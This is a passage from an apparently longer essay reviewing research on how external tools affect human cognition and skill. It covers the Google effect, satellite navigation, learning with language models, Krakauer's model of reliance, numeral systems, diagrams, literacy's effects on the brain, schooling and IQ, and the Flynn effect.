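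A later attempt to reproduce that result failed. In 2018 Colin Camerer and colleagues published repeats of 21 social science experiments from Science and Nature. They repeated this one with 234 people and found no significant effect. Betsy Sparrow, who led the original research, objected that they had shown people each word several times and had asked for the six-digit number only at the end of a block of words. She also thought the computer terms, which dated from 2006, were obsolete.

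In *No conclusive evidence that difficult general knowledge questions cause a “Google Stroop effect”*, Hesselmann (2020) tried the experiment again with these criticisms in mind. He used up-to-date German words, showed each word once and gave people a new number every time. After hard questions, the 89 people in his analysis took an average of 821 milliseconds to respond to computer words and 825 to respond to other words. His data were about five times as probable if the effect did not exist as if it did.

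Neither attempt repeated the experiments on recall, which matter more for understanding how external storage affects memory. Schooler and Storm (2021), in *Saved information is remembered less well than deleted information*, tested recall and found the Google effect only among participants whose practice session had shown that saving worked reliably. They found no sign of it when practice had shown that the computer might lose the file. People seem to remember saved information less well only if they trust the storage.

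The name "Google effect" may also be misleading, because the effect may be as old as external memory. The Psychologist, the magazine of the British Psychological Society, pointed out that the 2011 study did not involve the internet, and that people might have forgotten just as much after writing the statements in a notebook or telling them to friends.

Forgetting what one has saved can make it easier to learn something new. Benjamin Storm and Sean Stone asked 20 students to study pairs of files, each containing ten common nouns, for 20 seconds a file. In half the rounds the students saved the first file before opening the second, and in the other half they just closed it. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Saving Old Information Can Boost Memory for New Information*, they remembered more of the second file when they had saved the first. Another 48 students showed the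 same benefit, except when they believed the saved file might not be there later. Scientific American adds that saving made no difference when the first file contained only two words, probably because two words were too few to interfere with learning the next list.

*Specifying the mechanisms behind benefits of saving-enhanced memory* (2021) reports three further experiments that replicated the benefit and extended it to learning movements. In one of them, people also remembered the saved words less well. Besides preserving a list, external storage can thus free some mental capacity for learning the next one. But all these experiments counted how much people recalled, and none tested whether saving a file lets someone relate more variables at once.

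### Maps, satellite navigation and unused skills

Forgetting a fact matters little if the file is still there. Losing a skill can be more serious, because opening a file won't bring it back. Krakauer (2026), in *Competitive and Complementary Tools*, cites an analysis of 53 earlier studies of what happens to skills when people stop using them. There was hardly any loss soon after training, but after a year without practice, performance had fallen by about 1.4 standard deviations, enough to take an average performer to roughly the bottom tenth. Krakauer fitted a curve to these results and estimated that cognitive skills reach half of their eventual loss in about 48 days and physical skills in about 106.

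Even experienced people can lose some of a skill they no longer practise. Airline pilots' ability to fly by hand, for example, is related much more closely to recent practice than to total flying experience.

A tool can cause this kind of disuse by doing a person's work for them, but two tools for the same job may have different effects. Krakauer cites an experiment in which people who followed satellite navigation learned less about their route than people who used a map or found the way unaided. A map reader has to work out where they are and which way to turn, while someone using satellite navigation can arrive without doing either, because the device works out the route and gives instructions.

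*Cognitive Debt*, an anonymous conference submission that reviews research on tools and thinking, reports that a 2020 study by Louisa Dahmani and Véronique Bohbot found a correlation of −0.20 to −0.22 between people's lifetime use of satellite navigation and their spatial memory. A correlation of that size accounts for only 4 or 5 per cent of the differences in spatial memory between people. When the researchers retested participants three years later, spatial memory had declined more in those who had used the devices more.

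Krakauer considers it unlikely that people used satellite navigation more because they had a poor sense of direction, since the heavier users did not begin with a poorer one. But people were not randomly assigned to use satellite navigation over the three years, and heavy users may have differed in other ways, such as how often they explored new places. *Cognitive Debt* therefore goes too far in describing the follow-up as confirmation that the devices caused the decline.

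### Learning and writing with language models

Language models can do much more of a task than a notebook can. They carry out steps of the work and often make some of the decisions about how to do it, so they could leave the user with even less practice. Randomised trials offer better evidence about this than surveys of existing users.

Hamsa Bastani and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning*, ran a trial with nearly a thousand high-school students in Turkey. Some practised mathematics with an ordinary chat interface to GPT-4, some with a version that gave hints designed by teachers instead of answers, and some without AI. During practice, grades were 48 per cent higher with the ordinary version than without AI, and 127 per cent higher with the hints. In a later exam taken without help, students who had practised with the ordinary version scored 17 per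 cent lower than those who had practised without AI, while those who had practised with the hints largely avoided this loss.

The ordinary chatbot improved students' assisted performance but reduced their unaided skill. A school that looked only at the practice grades would have concluded that it was helping them learn.

In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026), Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin found a similar effect in adults. They asked 52 programmers, most early in their careers, to complete tasks with a Python library they had not used before. Those with an AI assistant did not finish significantly faster, and they averaged 50 per cent in a quiz afterwards, compared with 67 per cent for those without one. Within the AI group, people who asked for explanations did better in the quiz than people who left the coding to the assistant. But participants chose how to use the assistant, so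 the more curious or careful programmers may have done better anyway.

Both trials involved people who were learning something new. They show that using AI can prevent a skill from forming, but not that it can destroy a skill someone already has.

Nataliya Kosmyna and colleagues at the MIT Media Lab looked for a lasting effect in *Your Brain on ChatGPT* (2025). Over four months, 54 people wrote essays using ChatGPT, a search engine or neither, while scalp electrodes recorded their brain activity. The ChatGPT users had weaker connectivity, meaning that activity in different parts of the brain was less closely coordinated, and they had trouble recalling what they had written. When some of them later wrote without ChatGPT, their connectivity remained weaker. *Cognitive Debt* takes its title from the study's name for this effect, but warns that the sample was small. Only 18 people took part in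 the final session, in which participants changed methods, and only some of those had started with ChatGPT. Connectivity also doesn't measure skill. Someone who has a program write part of an essay has less to do, so one would expect less brain activity whether or not the person could still write well alone.

Gilbert and his co-authors consider fears about lasting decline overstated. They argue that people predict long-term harm from short-term evidence and overlook the harm of refusing a helpful tool. An older person who avoids reminders to exercise their memory may miss their medication. In one experiment they review, using reminders did not affect unaided memory afterwards, at least in the short term. This is good evidence about reminders but weaker evidence about chatbots, because someone who sets a reminder still does the task, whereas a chatbot may do it for them.

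Losing an unaided skill may not matter as long as the tool is available. A driver with no sense of direction can still reach their destination by following a satnav. But people also use some of these skills to check and guide their tools, and losing those can make their performance worse even with the tool. The same driver might not notice that the satnav is heading for a town with the same name in another county.

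### Krakauer's tipping point

In the same July 2026 paper, Krakauer turned these observations into a mathematical model of how skill and reliance affect each other. The model follows a person who has access to a tool for some task, using two equations:

dι/dt = r(1 − x)(ι<sub>max</sub> − ι) − μxι

dx/dt = βaσ(ι<sub>c</sub> − ι)(1 − x) − (α(1 − a) + ε)x

The left-hand sides are the rates at which competence and reliance change over time. Some of the letters also appear in Henrich's formula for population size, but they mean different things here.

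| Symbol | Meaning | Krakauer's standard value |
|---|---|---|
| ι | Competence: how well the person would do the task without the tool, from 0 to 1 | Changes over time |
| x | Reliance: the probability that the person hands a step to the tool, from 0 to 1 | Changes over time |
| a | Availability of the tool, from 0 to 1 | Varied to see what happens |
| r | How fast practice builds competence | 1.0 |
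| ι<sub>max</sub> | The highest competence that practice with this tool can build | 1.0 |
| μ | How fast competence decays when the tool does the steps | 1.2 |
| β | How strongly availability increases reliance | 3.0 |
| ι<sub>c</sub> | The level of competence below which the tool becomes very tempting | 0.5 |
| σ | An S-shaped function that is near 0 when competence is well above ι<sub>c</sub> and near 1 when it is well below | Slope of 12 |
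| α | How fast reliance falls when the tool is unavailable | 1.0 |
| ε | How fast reliance falls regardless of availability | 0.10 |

In the first equation, competence grows when people do steps themselves and shrinks when they hand steps over to the tool. Growth slows as competence approaches its ceiling, ι<sub>max</sub>. In the second, reliance grows when the tool is available and competence is low, and falls when the tool is often unavailable. Together the equations form a loop in which people who become less competent rely on the tool more, practice less, and lose more competence.

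Because of this loop, two people with the same tool can end up with very different levels of competence. When availability is 0.6, competence settles at either 0.99 or 0.19. The equations imply that a person at the higher level hands over about 1 per cent of the steps and a person at the lower level about 78 per cent. A third balance point, at 0.67, is unstable, so a slight rise in competence from there leads to the higher level and a slight fall to the lower one.

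Both the high and low states are possible only when availability is between about 0.38 and 0.87. Above about 0.87, the high state disappears and even a well-trained person's competence collapses to around 0.07. It recovers only if availability then falls below about 0.38, where the low state disappears. A person who has never learned the skill becomes dependent as soon as availability exceeds about 0.38.

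Krakauer uses this to explain why adults who learned arithmetic as children can usually still do it after decades with a calculator, while a child who gets the same calculator before learning arithmetic may never build the skill. He recommends teaching arithmetic before calculators and programming before coding agents.

The ceiling, ι<sub>max</sub>, depends on what Krakauer calls transparency, the share of a tool's workings that its user can reconstruct in their own mind. He gives satellite navigation a value of 0.25 and a map, before adjusting for its size, a value of 0.93. These are his own estimates, since he had no data to calculate them from. If the ceiling is below 0.5, practice can never lift competence out of the range where the tool is very tempting, and every user becomes dependent, however skilled they were at first. Krakauer places language models in two positions, depending on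 how people use them. Someone who reconstructs and checks the answers can learn from them, but someone who simply accepts them cannot, because the model is far too large to reconstruct.

The conclusion about skilled users follows partly from the model's assumptions. In the simulations of transparency, Krakauer does not let anyone start with a competence above the ceiling. An expert navigator who switches on a device with a ceiling of 0.25 therefore begins at 0.25 or less, whatever they knew beforehand. The model also leaves out practice with other tools or with none, which a real navigator can get by walking without the device.

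Go is a difficult case for the idea that people learn little from opaque tools. No player can reconstruct how a strong Go program works. Yet *Cognitive Debt* summarises the philosopher Andy Clark's point that, after such programs appeared, human players began exploring neglected strategies and did not merely copy the programs' moves. Krakauer's model can explain this by treating the program as a coach, but in that case how people use a tool may matter more than how transparent it is.

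Krakauer grades the evidence for each part of the model. He considers it strong for the basic processes: practice builds competence, disuse erodes it, and people offload more when a tool is available and their competence is low. He grades it moderate for three other parts, which he says have only correlational support and treats as predictions to test. The first is that two stable states exist. The evidence for this is indirect and comes mainly from aviation, where pilots who rarely fly by hand lose confidence and then prefer the automation. The second is that a person's performance with a tool can stay high while their unaided skill collapses. He grades this claim moderate because the studies behind it were short. Bastani's trial gives it some experimental support, although the trial compared groups of learners and did not follow a decline in people who already had the skill. The third is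 a "capacity wall", a size of task beyond which a partial mental copy of a tool no longer helps.

Krakauer's strong grade for the effect of prior learning on the point of collapse seems generous, because the evidence comes from pilots, drivers and experts at calculating on an imagined abacus, who differ in much more than their earlier training. He acknowledges that no previous study has measured competence, reliance and the point of collapse together. The thresholds of 0.38 and 0.87 follow from the values he chose for the other parameters. Availability has no unit, so a teacher could not convert 0.38 into hours of calculator use a week.

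He proposes an experiment to test whether there is a tipping point. Researchers would gradually make a tool more available to a group until their unaided skill collapsed, then gradually make it less available. If the model is right, the skill should return only when availability is much lower than it was at the collapse. If the skill returned at about the same level, ordinary practice and disuse would be enough to explain the loss.

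## How notation and machines take over calculation

Notebooks, files and search engines mainly store information. Someone still has to transform it, and numerals, diagrams and machines help with that. Arithmetic is the easiest case to examine, because one can write out every step of a sum and count what a person has to keep in mind.

### One multiplication done three ways

Suppose someone hears "27 times 34" and has nothing to write with. A common method is to multiply 27 by 30, then by 4, and add the results. Twenty thirties are 600 and seven thirties are 210, which makes 810. Twenty fours are 80. While working out seven fours, the person has to remember the 7, the 4, the 80 and the 810, as well as which steps are left. Working memory can hold only about four numbers at once. Seven fours are 28, so 27 times 4 is 80 + 28 = 108, and the answer is 810 + 108 = 918.

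Multiplying 27 by 34 takes the same four products in written place-value numerals, in which a digit's position shows whether it means units, tens or hundreds. Four sevens are 28, so the person writes 8 and carries 2. Four twos are 8, and the carried 2 makes 10, so the first line reads 108. The second line comes to 810 in the same way, and adding the columns gives 918. The person never holds more than two small numbers in mind at once, such as the carried 2 and the 8.

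In Roman numerals, 27 times 34 is written XXVII times XXXIIII, with 4 as IIII for simplicity. A person multiplies every symbol in one number by every symbol in the other. That takes 35 products, but they are very easy, because multiplying by I changes nothing, X times X is C, and V times X is L. The results are six Cs, three Ls, fourteen Xs, four Vs and eight Is. Exchanging five Is for a V, two Vs for an X and so on turns these into DCCCCXVIII, or 918.

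| Method | Products to work out | Multiplication facts needed, apart from multiplying by one | Most numbers in mind at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the head | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Written place-value numerals | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| Written Roman numerals | 35 | 2 | 1 |

Roman arithmetic is slow, but a 2008 study by Dirk Schlimm and Hansjörg Neth showed that the Roman system has no limitations in principle for basic arithmetic (cited in Lengnink and Schlimm 2010, *Learning and understanding numeral systems*). Schlimm and Neth modelled addition and multiplication in Roman and place-value numerals and compared the elementary steps. The Roman procedures took less mental effort but more steps on paper, because they used many symbols. A child who learns place-value numerals has to memorise 36 products, from 2 × 2 to 9 × 9, and then saves time on every later calculation.

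The Romans probably multiplied on a counting board rather than on paper. According to World History Commons' *History of Pre-Modern Math*, people did arithmetic by moving counters on a board and used Roman numerals to write down the result. Two counters on the tens line and one in the space for fifties make 70, which is easy to write as LXX. Herbert Bruderer, a historian of computing, also believes that the Romans calculated on the abacus. He notes in Communications of the ACM that people can calculate very fast on such devices, though multiplication and division are more demanding.

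Chiang's comparison of Arabic with Roman numerals leaves out the counting board, which the Romans used to calculate. Place-value numerals do have an advantage over the board, because people can calculate and keep a record in the same medium. Someone else can then check a long sum and find the mistake, whereas each move on a board erases the previous position.

### What a numeral shows and what its reader must know

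Zhang and Norman (1993), in *A Cognitive Taxonomy of Numeration Systems*, explain the strength of place-value numerals by dividing each small product into five steps. To multiply the 2 in 27 by the 3 in 34, a person has to:

1. find the power of ten that goes with each digit (both are tens, so 1 and 1);
2. add the powers (1 + 1 = 2);
3. find the value of each digit (2 and 3);
4. multiply those values (2 × 3 = 6);
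5. attach the power to the product (6 × 10<sup>2</sup> = 600).

A digit's position on the page shows its power, so Zhang and Norman's rule makes steps 1, 2 and 5 external. Step 3 is internal, because nothing about the shape of a 3 shows that it means three. Step 4 is also internal for anyone who has memorised the multiplication table. The ancient Greeks wrote 20 as the letter κ and 30 as λ. A reader had to know that κ meant both two and tens, so all five steps took place in the head.

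This analysis shows where the steps happen but does not measure how long they take. A practised Greek clerk could have learned κ times λ as a single fact and skipped most of the steps. The worldwide use of Arabic numerals does not prove they are the best for calculating, since people also adopt a notation because everyone around them uses it.

In any numeral system, a larger base makes numbers shorter but multiplication tables longer. Counting with one stone per object requires no table, but showing the answer to 27 × 34 takes 918 stones. The Babylonians used base 60, for which a full table has 1,711 products, leaving out zero and one and counting each pair once.

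### Diagrams and falling blocks

A numeral system can change how much mental work a calculation takes without changing the information. Larkin and Simon (1987), in *Why a Diagram is (Sometimes) Worth Ten Thousand Words*, found that a text and a diagram can likewise contain the same information but differ greatly in how much work it takes to draw a conclusion. They call two representations informationally equivalent if a person could construct each from the other, and also computationally equivalent if any conclusion that is quick and easy to draw from one is quick and easy to draw from the other.

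In one of Larkin and Simon's examples, two weights hang from ropes and three pulleys, and the problem is to find how many times heavier the second weight must be for everything to stay still. Finding the answer, five, takes seven short inferences, for example that a rope has the same tension on both sides of a pulley. They applied the same rules of physics to a list of sentences describing the problem and to a diagram of it. With the list, the solver had to search for the relevant sentences at each step, and examined items 138 times in all. With the diagram, everything needed for the next inference was in the same place or next to it, so the solver had almost nothing to search.

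The diagram removes the searching, and with it the strain of remembering a tension while looking for the next rope, but the reader still has to make all seven inferences. The figure of 138 comes from a simple model that goes through the list in order, and a human reader might search more cleverly. A diagram is also useless to someone who has not learned to make inferences from it, which is how Larkin and Simon explain physics professors' complaint that students refuse to draw diagrams.

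People can work through a diagram of pulleys in steps because each inference involves only a few neighbouring parts. Halford's five-variable bar graphs were diagrams too, but people could not read them this way because a five-way interaction depends on every bar at once.

People can also avoid a mental step by doing it physically. In the video game Tetris, players turn and shift falling shapes to complete rows. Kirsh and Maglio (1994), in *On Distinguishing Epistemic from Pragmatic Action*, report that a player can turn a shape by 90 degrees with a keystroke in as little as 100 milliseconds. They estimate that imagining the same turn takes 800 to 1,200 milliseconds, based on a pilot test with only three players. It is therefore faster to turn the shape and look at it, which Kirsh and Maglio call an epistemic action, meaning a physical action whose main purpose is to make thinking easier.

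Players also turned shapes more often than they needed to. They turned shapes with four orientations more than 1.5 times on average, the number they would have needed if they had decided where to put each shape before touching it. Sometimes they turned a shape before it had fully appeared, which revealed the hidden part 150 to 300 milliseconds sooner. They were most likely to do this when neither the visible part nor its position on the screen was enough to identify the shape.

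Researchers disagree about whether experts do this more than beginners. Maglio and Kirsh, in *Epistemic Action Increases With Skill*, found that players reversed a larger proportion of their moves as they improved. Destefano, Lindstedt and Gray (2011), in *Use of Complementary Actions Decreases with Expertise*, concluded the opposite. Berry, in the *Journal of Expertise*, sides with the 2011 study and reports that it linked the seemingly unnecessary moves to players switching goals. If so, some of the extra turns may reflect a change of mind. Berry also expects people to need fewer outside aids as a problem becomes familiar. For instance, a college student can divide 105 by 10 without scratch paper, while a younger child might need it.

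### Counting words

Words for numbers are among the tools people calculate with. The Pirahã, a hunter-gatherer people in the Amazon, have no words for exact numbers. In a study published in 2004, the psychologist Peter Gordon asked them to match quantities of objects. According to Hawks's *Understanding numbers as cognitive technology*, they could remember and match two or three objects, but their accuracy fell quickly when they had to remember five or more.

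Frank, Everett and colleagues (2008), in *Number as a cognitive technology*, repeated Gordon's matching tasks. Pirahã speakers matched even large numbers of objects perfectly unless the task required memory, when they made mistakes. They also found that the language has no word even for "one". The term researchers had translated that way referred to different quantities depending on whether the speaker was describing quantities in increasing or decreasing order. So the Pirahã understood exact equality, but had no reliable way to remember an exact quantity once the objects were out of sight.

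English speakers have the same difficulty when they cannot count. In *Language as a Cognitive Technology*, Frank, Fedorenko and Gibson had Americans do similar tasks while also doing a verbal one, and the Americans performed much like the Pirahã. *Verbal interference suppresses exact numerical representation*, a later paper by Frank, Fedorenko and colleagues (2011), supports the same conclusion.

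The Pirahã and Americans differ in far more than number words, so Pitt, Gibson and Piantadosi, in *Exact Number Concepts Are Limited to the Verbal Count Range*, compared 30 people from one society, the Tsimane' of Bolivia, where some adults can count much higher than others. They estimated the point at which each person stopped matching quantities exactly and began to approximate. According to MIT's *Study suggests words are needed to think about numbers*, most could match exactly only up to the highest number they could count to. People who count higher may also have had more schooling, so this comparison does not isolate the effect of words. But schooling cannot explain why educated Americans did badly when they were unable to count.

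Number words are a clear example of a tool that eases a limit of the brain. Counting is an operation, and the last word in the count stores the result. Speakers carry these words everywhere, so it is hard to say how skilled an adult would be with numbers without them.

### The abacus in the mind

After enough practice, some abacus users stop touching the beads and calculate on an imagined board. Krakauer notes that these experts use brain areas involved in vision and space instead of rehearsing numbers in words. Michael Frank and David Barner concluded in a 2012 paper on children in India who had learned the technique that the children stored the imagined abacus as a row of columns, with each column as one visual unit. Verbal interference disrupted their sums much less than it did those of untrained people.

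The children could picture only about three or four abacus columns, each representing one digit. The mental abacus therefore makes each item held in working memory more useful without enlarging working memory itself, because the position of the beads in a column both represents a digit and shows how to add to it.

In a randomised trial published in 2016, Barner, Frank and colleagues tested the technique with 204 Indian schoolchildren aged five to seven at the start. For three years, some had mental abacus lessons while the others had extra lessons in ordinary mathematics. The abacus group became better at arithmetic, but their working memory and other basic mental abilities did not improve more than the other group's. Children who began with better spatial working memory learned the technique better, so its benefits still depended partly on the individual brain. Krakauer cites research on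 the limited transfer of abacus training to support the ceiling in his model.

### What computers leave for people to do

Machines can take over the operations altogether. During the Second World War, the US Army needed tables of artillery shell paths, and a skilled person with a desk calculator took about 20 hours to work out each path. ENIAC, an electronic computer completed in 1945, took about 30 seconds, which is about 2,400 times faster. But planning a new problem for ENIAC could take weeks, and setting its switches and cables could take days more.

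An ordinary laptop now does billions of multiplications a second. Computers have almost removed the limit that slow human arithmetic used to set on calculations that someone can specify exactly. Premise 3 of the argument against headroom is strongest for these calculations. But a faster processor does not shorten the time a person spends deciding what to calculate or working out what the answer means.

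Those decisions can be wrong even when the arithmetic is right. In 2010 the economists Carmen Reinhart and Kenneth Rogoff reported that countries with public debt above 90 per cent of GDP had average growth of −0.1 per cent. In 2013 Thomas Herndon, Michael Ash and Robert Pollin checked the spreadsheet and calculated 2.2 per cent instead. One formula had omitted five countries, but most of the difference came from which years the analysis included and how it weighted each country. The software had correctly averaged the cells it was given. Reinhart and Rogoff admitted the formula error but defended their weighting, and faster computers could not settle that disagreement.

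Proof assistants extend this help from arithmetic to logic. They are programs that check whether every step of a proof, written in a formal language, follows from the steps before it. In 1998 the mathematician Thomas Hales announced a proof of the Kepler conjecture, which says that no arrangement of equal spheres is denser than the pyramid in which grocers stack oranges. The proof depended on long computer calculations. After several years, the referees said they were 99 per cent certain it was correct but could not check all of it. Hales then led a team that rewrote the proof for proof assistants, and in 2014 the programs confirmed it.

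The programs completed the checking that the referees could not, but people had found the strategy and divided the problem into cases, and rewriting the proof took them more than a decade. A proof assistant cannot check whether the formal statement means what mathematicians intended. If someone had defined "density" wrongly, the program could have accepted a valid proof of a different theorem. Whether a person or an AI system writes the proof, someone still has to check that the definitions describe the original problem.

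## What literacy and schooling change in the brain and in test scores

People have to learn to use numerals, diagrams and proof assistants, and most of that learning starts at school. If school also gave them a larger working memory or a faster brain, culture would be relieving the brain's limits by improving the brain itself. Neuroscientists have looked for such a change in brain scans, and psychologists in test scores.

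### How reading takes over part of the visual system

Writing is about five thousand years old, and most people could not read until long after books became cheap, so natural selection has had no time to produce a part of the brain for reading. Yet in people who can read, a small area on the underside of the left hemisphere, called the visual word form area, responds strongly to written words. It is in nearly the same place whatever the script. Stanislas Dehaene and Laurent Cohen proposed that learning to read retrains visual cortex that already recognised other shapes, a process they call neuronal recycling.

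Dehaene, Pegado and colleagues (2010) scanned 63 adults from Portugal and Brazil for *How Learning to Read Changes the Cortical Networks for Vision and Language*. Ten could not read, 22 had missed school but learned to read as adults, and 31 had learned as children at school. Including the late readers let the researchers separate the effects of reading from those of going to school. The participants looked at strings of letters, faces, houses, tools and checkerboards, and listened to speech, while the scanner tracked blood flow as a sign of brain activity.

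The better people read, the more strongly the word area responded to letters. Reading performance accounted for about 46 per cent of the differences between individuals in this response. In readers, written sentences also activated almost all of the left-hemisphere network that handles spoken language. So the visual system learns to recognise strings of letters and passes the result to language areas that people already use for speech.

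A brain area that processes the sounds of speech responded about twice as strongly to spoken sentences in good readers as in people who could not read. Later scans of Hindi readers did not show this difference. Hindi script is built around syllables, so the effect may depend on learning an alphabet.

People who had learned to read as adults showed nearly all the changes, and a modest level of reading was enough to establish the response to letters. The late readers in Brazil, who read slowly, used a wider network on both sides of the brain, including areas associated with effortful reading.

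### Whether reading displaces faces

Faces produced a weaker response in the word area of schooled readers than in that of people from similar social backgrounds who could not read. This raised the question of whether reading makes people worse at recognising faces, which Dehaene and his co-authors left to future research. They described the competition between words and faces as modest. The strongest responses to faces had not changed, and the reduction was in the surrounding cortex, mainly in people who had learned to read as children.

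A larger study in northern India found no such loss. Hervais-Adelman, Kumar and colleagues (2019), in *Learning to read recycles visual cortical networks without destruction*, compared adults who ranged from illiterate to highly literate. According to the Max Planck Institute for Psycholinguistics' *Learning to read boosts the visual brain* (2019), the study included more than ninety adults, and the areas that respond to faces, houses and tools were no smaller in readers and had not moved. Responses to text and to faces were more alike in readers, which suggests that reading shares cortex with face recognition.

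Readers and non-readers differ in other ways, and in the Indian sample the non-readers were older and more often women. *Reading instruction causes changes in category-selective visual cortex* reports a trial that avoided this problem by randomly assigning five-year-olds to lessons in reading or in spoken language. The two kinds of lesson changed visual cortex differently, but there was no clear trade-off between words and other images. But the trial covered only the first steps in reading, so a trade-off could still appear later.

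In *The emergence of the visual word form* (2018), Dehaene-Lambertz, Monzalvo and Dehaene scanned ten six-year-olds six or seven times each, before and during their first year at school. The response to words developed mostly in patches of cortex that had previously shown only a weak preference for tools, while established responses to faces did not change. The team revised the recycling theory to say that reading takes over cortex that has not yet specialised, which may limit how far face areas later expand but does not remove existing specialisation.

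Behavioural tests also count against a general loss in visual recognition. *Does Neuronal Recycling Result in Destructive Competition?* found that, among 97 people from the same social background, better readers were better at recognising objects, including faces. In *Literacy acquisition facilitates inversion effects for faces*, adults who could not read were less accurate with upright faces than adults who could. *Let's face it* reports a difference in how readers process faces, as they found it easier to judge one part of a face while ignoring the rest.

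If learning to read had clearly weakened face processing, that would have suggested that skills must share a fixed capacity. Finding no loss does not mean that capacity grew, because visual cortex may already have had unused capacity.

### Reading without school

In the early 1930s, the Soviet psychologist Alexander Luria compared illiterate villagers in remote parts of Uzbekistan and Kirghizia with people who had some literacy training, according to Rozenberg Quarterly. In his best-known problem, he told people that all bears in the Far North are white and that Novaya Zemlya is in the Far North, then asked what colour the bears there are. One villager replied that he had only ever seen a black bear. People with even a little schooling usually answered "white". Luria concluded that social change and schooling had moved people from concrete to abstract thinking.

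His comparison could not separate the effect of schooling from that of other changes, because the people with some schooling had often also joined collective farms and taken on new kinds of work. The villager may also have been able to reason well but thought it foolish to make claims about bears he had never seen.

Researchers could study reading separately from schooling among the Vai of Liberia, who teach one another their own script outside school. A Vai speaker invented the script in the nineteenth century. According to Spinuzzi (2018), in *Reading :: The Psychology of Literacy*, Sylvia Scribner and Michael Cole planned their fieldwork there with Luria's expedition in mind. Scribner and Cole (1978), in *Literacy without Schooling*, report that 20 to 25 per cent of Vai men could read the script. They gave questionnaires and tests to more than 700 adults.

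People with more years of formal schooling did better on the tests of sorting and verbal reasoning. Those who could read only the Vai script did no better than those who could not read. So the general improvement that earlier researchers had credited to writing seemed to come from school, where pupils get a lot of practice treating each problem as an example of a wider class.

Scribner and Cole then looked at what the Vai used writing for and designed tests based on those uses. Vai readers wrote and received between one and forty letters a month. When asked to explain a board game to someone who had never seen it, they gave much more information than non-readers, whether they spoke face to face or dictated a letter. They usually began by saying what the message was about, which is also how Vai letters begin.

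Another test involved a skill needed to read the script. The script has no spaces between words and does not mark tone, so a reader has to say syllables aloud in different ways until they form words. Advanced readers understood recorded sentences broken into syllables better than everyone else did, but they had no advantage when the recording paused between whole words.

These skills transferred beyond reading, but only to closely related tasks, and on every test some non-readers also scored highly. Scribner and Cole accepted that reading might have wider effects in a society that used it for more purposes. Their results contradict the idea that literacy automatically produces abstract thought, but do not rule out broader benefits from reading science or law for twenty years.

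*Infant-directed input and literacy effects on phonological processing* cites a study with a contrary result. The study included self-taught readers and people who had attended school without learning to read, and it found that literacy itself affected working memory. Readers may be able to remember a word by its spelling as well as its sound. In Dehaene's scans, when people judged whether a spoken item was a real word, the visual word form area became active in readers but not in people who could not read. Remembering the spelling too could improve a memory score without adding any capacity.

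### What a year of education adds to an IQ score

Intelligence tests give a broader measure of what school does. Test makers set the average score at 100 and scale the results so that about two-thirds of people score between 85 and 115. People with more education score higher, but that alone doesn't show that education raised their scores, because children who score well also tend to stay in education longer. *Education, intelligence and Alzheimer’s disease* used genetic differences between people to test both explanations and found effects of similar size in each direction. It estimated that a year of schooling adds 0.16 standard deviations, or about 2.4 IQ points.

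*How Much Does Education Improve Intelligence?* (2018), a meta-analysis by Stuart Ritchie and Elliot Tucker-Drob, combined studies designed to deal with this problem. It covered 142 estimates from 42 data sets and more than 600,000 people, and found a gain of roughly one to five IQ points for each additional year of education. *A formal model accounting for measurement reliability shows attenuated effect* gives the averages for the three study designs.

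| Design | Who is compared | IQ points per extra year | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| School-age cut-off | Children born just before and just after the date that decides when they start school | 5.23 | Researchers test the children while they are young, so the gain may fade |
| Policy change | People who had to stay at school longer after a reform and people who did not | 2.06 | The result applies mainly to those who would have left early |
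| Earlier test score | People with similar scores in youth who then had different amounts of education | 1.20 | The early test measures ability imperfectly |

The last design can mistake an existing difference in ability for an effect of university. Two teenagers might both score 110, one because she had a lucky day and the other because he had an unlucky one. He is more likely to go to university and to score higher on another test years later, so university will appear to have raised his score, although he was ahead from the start. *A formal model* allowed for this kind of error and found a smaller effect of higher education.

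Norway's school reform is one of the best tests of extra schooling. Between 1955 and 1972 the government raised compulsory education from seven years to nine, and different areas made the change at different times. *Is Education Associated With Improvements in General Cognitive Ability, or in Specific Skills?* (Ritchie, Bates and Deary, 2015) reports that each additional year added an average of 3.7 points to the scores of more than 100,000 men who took a test for military service at 19. *Does higher education hone cognitive functioning and learning efficacy?* reports a gain of nearly two to four points for each year of secondary school among Scandinavian conscripts.

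These gains are substantial, but nobody has shown that they accumulate year after year. If they did, twelve years of school at five points a year would add sixty points, enough to take a person from far below average to far above it.

### General ability or particular skills

People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, and psychologists call the ability common to these tests general cognitive ability. Education could raise test scores by improving this general ability or by improving particular skills. Ritchie, Bates and Deary studied 1,091 Scots who had taken an intelligence test at 11 and took ten different tests at about 70. They compared statistical models in which education affected general ability, particular skills, or both. In the model that best fit the data, education improved particular skills directly and had no effect on general ability.

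Almost all Swedish men used to take tests for military service at around 18, on dates that were close to random, so some had spent more days at school by then than others of the same age. Magnus Carlsson and colleagues found in *The Effect of Schooling on Cognitive Skills* (2015) that ten extra school days raised scores on vocabulary and technical knowledge by about one per cent of a standard deviation. At that rate, a school year of 180 days would add about 2.7 IQ points. Extra school days did not raise scores on logic and spatial puzzles.

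The Swedish result covers only the last part of secondary school, and younger children may gain more in reasoning. Judd and Kievit (2025), in *No effect of additional education on long-term brain structure*, cite several studies in which education did improve reasoning. *Education and Cognitive Functioning Across the Life Span* suggests that school might raise reasoning scores by stimulating brain development, or by teaching strategies and test-taking skills that help with unfamiliar puzzles. For example, someone who learns to check each row of a puzzle for a pattern will score higher without being able to hold more of it in mind.

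### A century of rising scores

IQ scores rose in many countries through most of the twentieth century, a trend called the Flynn effect after the political scientist James Flynn. *One Century of Global IQ Gains* (Pietschnig and Voracek, 2015) combined results from nearly four million people in 31 countries and estimated a rise of about 2.8 points a decade. At that rate, an average person from a century ago would score about 72 by today's standards, close to the cutoff psychologists use when diagnosing intellectual disability.

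Flynn argued that modern people have learned to sort things into abstract categories and to take hypothetical questions seriously. He used Luria's interviews to show how people without those habits answer questions. He did not believe that most of his grandparents' generation had been disabled, and on this view the villager and his great-grandchildren could have had equally good brains.

Longer schooling probably explains part of the rise, but it cannot explain all of it. Scores rose about twice as fast on unfamiliar reasoning puzzles as on tests of knowledge, the opposite of what Carlsson found for extra school days. Better nutrition and health, smaller families and greater familiarity with puzzles may all have contributed, and better nutrition could have improved brains as well as scores.

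There is little sign that working memory has improved. In 2015, Gilles Gignac reported that average scores on a test in which people repeat lists of digits had not risen in 85 years. In 2017, Peera Wongupparaj and colleagues found that over four decades scores rose slightly for digits repeated in order but fell slightly for digits repeated backwards, which is harder because people have to rearrange the list.

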